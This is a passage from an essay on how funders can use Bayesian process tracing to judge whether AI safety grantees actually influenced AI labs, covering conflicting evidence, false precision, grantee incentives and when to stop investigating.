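| Lab statements | What the lab is willing to credit | Praise that costs the lab nothing | Low | The lab |
| Confidential review | Whether advice changed the lab's plans | An incomplete search | High | The lab |

A funder learns most by combining kinds of evidence that could mislead for different reasons. Politeness could explain both a friendly letter and a friendly interview with the person who signed it. It is much less likely to explain both a friendly interview and a lab procedure that repeats an odd choice from the grantee's memo.

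The lab has some power to block almost every kind of evidence except career moves, which are the weakest evidence that it learned anything. A funder should therefore record which evidence it tried to get and who refused. If the lab turns down every request about every grantee, the funder can't learn anything about a particular grantee from the refusals. If the lab lets assessors review four grantees' claims but not a fifth's, the funder has some reason to wonder why.

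### When the evidence conflicts

A common conflict is a warm letter from a lab whose staff don't mention the grantee. In the invented case, suppose the researcher had described the new test without naming the grantee. The chance of that is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, so the ratio is 0.63. Multiplying this by the letter's ratio of 1.6 gives almost exactly 1, so the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the funder's estimate stays at 27%, where it was after hearing the grantee's claim. The 0.6 already includes the possibility that staff absorbed the idea and forgot its source.

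The labels on the tests can't settle such conflicts. Befani gives two examples that someone relying on the labels would call contradictory, because an investigator finds a smoking gun but the claim fails a hoop test. In the first, the smoking gun is 10 times as likely if the claim is true, and the failure is 10 times as likely if it is false, so a claim that started at 50% stays at 50%. In the second, the smoking gun is only 3 times as likely if the claim is true, while the failure is 20 times as likely if it is false, so the probability drops from 50% to 13%.

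One document can also outweigh the testimony of several people. Suppose an assessor finds a lab plan that predates the grantee's memo and already schedules the second test for June. The chance of finding such a plan is perhaps 2% if the claim is true (it isn't zero, because the lab might have abandoned the plan without the memo) and 40% if it is false. The probability that the claim is true then falls from 88% to 26%. Both researchers and the letter writer may still have been sincere, since they may have heard the idea from the grantee without knowing that another team had planned the test.

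Before calculating anything, the funder should check that the sources disagree about the same thing. A former employee who says the lab ignored a grantee may be thinking of a training method it refused to change, while a current employee who says it listened may be thinking of the second test. The sources may also disagree about whether changing a manager's mind counts as influence if the lab does nothing differently.

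### Guesses that look like measurements

Critics can fairly say that writing a guess as a number makes it look like a measurement. Fairfield and Charman, who favour the Bayesian approach, warn of "false precision" and note that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning a complicated story into a probability. When evidence conflicts, small changes to the numbers can reverse the conclusion. They also found that a day or two of intensive teaching wasn't enough for people to use the method well. Their worked analysis of one case was longer than the original article, which covered four cases.

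Befani reasonably replies that people also make mistakes without numbers. In one experiment, participants knew that one bag held 70% red balls and another held 30%. They drew 12 balls from one bag without knowing which it was, putting each back before the next draw, and got eight reds. On average, they put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at 70%, but the correct answer was 97%. Befani concludes that people tend to give evidence too little weight.

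But those participants knew what was in each bag, and one draw didn't affect the next. A funder has to guess how often a lab researcher would mention a grantee that had no influence, and the researchers talk to each other. Treating their mentions like draws from a bag produced the 96% in the invented case. Some of the caution that was a mistake in the experiment may be sensible when the sources are colleagues.

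The numbers are most useful for finding out why people disagree, as Fairfield and Charman also argue. Suppose one grantmaker arrives at 88% and another at 64%. If they compare their inputs, they may find that they differ only on how often staff would mention the grantee without having used its advice. They can then ask staff at another lab. They might not have discovered this if they had only called the claim "fairly convincing" and "not that convincing".

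To reduce false precision, a funder can have two people choose the numbers separately before the interviews, and report a range. Those who dislike numbers can use Befani's verbal scale, on which "cautious confidence" means 70% to 85%. Befani also warns that people who want a claim to be true should distrust their own low estimates of how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false. For example, a grantmaker who likes a grantee will easily believe that nobody would praise it without good reason.

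### How grantees may respond

A more serious objection is that grantees will change their behaviour once they know a funder rewards influence. Nobody seems to have measured this among safety researchers, but the incentives are clear enough.

A grantee could improve its record by recommending only what labs already want to do. Suppose a lab accepts recommendations for small improvements to its paperwork 60% of the time, and each improvement is worth 1 unit of safety. It accepts recommendations to stop a risky training method only 10% of the time, but stopping is worth 20 units. On average, a paperwork recommendation is worth 0.6 units and a training recommendation is worth 2. A funder who counted accepted recommendations would give six times as much credit for the paperwork, much of which the lab might have improved anyway.

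Grantees might also soften their criticism to keep the lab's staff friendly. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its decisions. If a funder also required a letter from the lab, the lab could both end a grantee's access and endanger its funding.

Finally, grantees might publish less. A grantee that sends a private memo to one lab can fairly easily claim credit for what that lab does next. If the grantee publishes the same idea, every lab can use it, but the grantee may never learn which ones did. The public paper might do more good but leave the grantee with a weaker case for its next grant.

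A funder can limit these effects by letting evidence of influence strengthen a grantee's case without requiring it. It can judge published work by its quality and give full credit for good advice that a lab rejected. It should ask every grantee to describe a time they told a lab something unwelcome, and be wary of grantees who can't recall one. It can also ask grantees to publish their advice once it is no longer confidential. If the funder checked a random sample of claims instead of asking every grantee for proof every year, grantees would have less reason to spend time collecting letters.

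None of this completely removes the pressure, since grantees will still notice what impresses their funder. But a funder who ignores influence instead pushes grantees to write papers that no lab needs.

### When to stop investigating

Befani suggests asking how strong the contrary evidence would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented case, the odds are 7.2, so the probability would fall below 50% only if new evidence had a likelihood ratio below about 0.14. A missing citation at a closed lab, with a ratio of 0.84, is too weak to do that, but an earlier plan for the same test could. The funder should stop investigating if the lab won't show anyone its plans and nothing else the funder could obtain would change its decision. It should also stop if every new source leads back to the same few people, or if the investigation would cost more than a better decision is worth.

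A funder can be nearly certain that a grantee had influence and still not know how much good it did. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. There may be a 90% chance that one grantee brought a minor check forward by two weeks, and a 30% chance that another stopped a dangerous training method. Ranking them by how certain their influence is would wrongly put the first grantee ahead.

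When the funder can't find any more evidence about influence, it can judge the grantee's work directly. If the confidentiality agreement allows it, two experts with no ties to the grantee can read the memo and say whether following it would make a lab safer, and whether a competent lab would already have known what it says. If the grantee developed a test, engineers can try it on a model whose weights are public. The funder can also look at the organization as a whole, including whether labs keep asking for its help.

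Good advice may still go unread, so the funder should at least confirm that the grantee can get it to someone who makes decisions. If the grantee can, and the experts think the advice is right and new, the funder has good reason to renew the grant even without knowing what the lab did with the last memo.
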